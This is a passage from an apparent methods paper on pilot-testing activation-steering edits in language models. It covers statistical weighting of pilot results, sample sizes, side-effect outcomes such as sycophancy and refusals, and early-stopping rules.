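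A small test of the edit in the target model quickly becomes more informative than results from other families. Suppose the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 40 points. A pilot with 25 prompts then has a standard error of 40/√25 = 8, the same as τ in the formality example. Under the random-effects model, the best estimate weights each source by one over its variance:

estimate = (pilot result/s² + μ/τ²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/τ²)

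With 25 prompts, the pilot result and the average from other families have equal weight, so a pilot result of −4 and an average of +6 combine to +1. With 400 prompts, the same pilot result has 16 times the weight of the average, and the estimate is −3.4. The results from the five other families are therefore about as informative as 25 prompts on the target model, and slightly less if we allow for uncertainty about μ. Researchers who can edit and run the target model have little reason to rely on a forecast alone.

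The size of the pilot depends on the smallest harmful effect that the researcher wants to catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of −δ with a one-sided 5% test, the number of prompts is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 40/δ)²

| True effect (points) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| −8 | 155 |
| −4 | 619 |
| −2 | 2,474 |

The test should run each prompt with and without the edit, and the 40 is the standard deviation of the difference between the two runs. Averaging several replies per prompt lowers this figure. The prompts should come from the intended use, and the checkpoint, chat template and dose should match what users will get.

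The pilot should also measure outcomes that the edit was not tuned for, since several of the apparent reversals occurred in such outcomes. For a formality edit, these might include accuracy, reply length, refusals, stated confidence and agreement with users who are wrong. The pilot should also cover behaviours that shifted in other families and any that a forecast from unedited activations suggests will shift.

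If ten such outcomes are each tested at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real harm. In a pilot, it makes more sense to keep the 5% threshold and retest any flagged outcome on new prompts, because a false alarm then requires only some extra runs.

Researchers usually want to stop early if an edit is clearly backfiring, but checking repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a bad result. A simple remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the 5% between them. With four checks, each uses 1.25%, and the effect has to be 2.24 standard errors below zero:

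| Prompts so far | Stop if the average effect is at or below |
|---|---|
| 250 | −5.7 |
| 500 | −4.0 |
| 750 | −3.3 |
| 1,000 | −2.8 |

This rule stops the pilot at most 5% of the time if the edit is harmless, and at least 82% of the time if the true effect is −4. The researcher should also stop the pilot if the share of broken replies exceeds a limit set in advance.

The researcher has less reason to stop early if the results are positive, because the remaining prompts are still needed to measure side effects. After all 1,000 prompts, an average above +2.1 is clear evidence of a positive effect in this model. A result between −2.8 and +2.1 leaves the direction unclear, and the researcher can run a new, larger pilot or not use the edit.

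A researcher who finds a reversal and flips the vector's sign has changed the recipe, and so needs to run a new pilot with new prompts. The flipped vector may also fail, as in Gemma-3-27B, where the vector against sycophancy and its negative both lowered the score.
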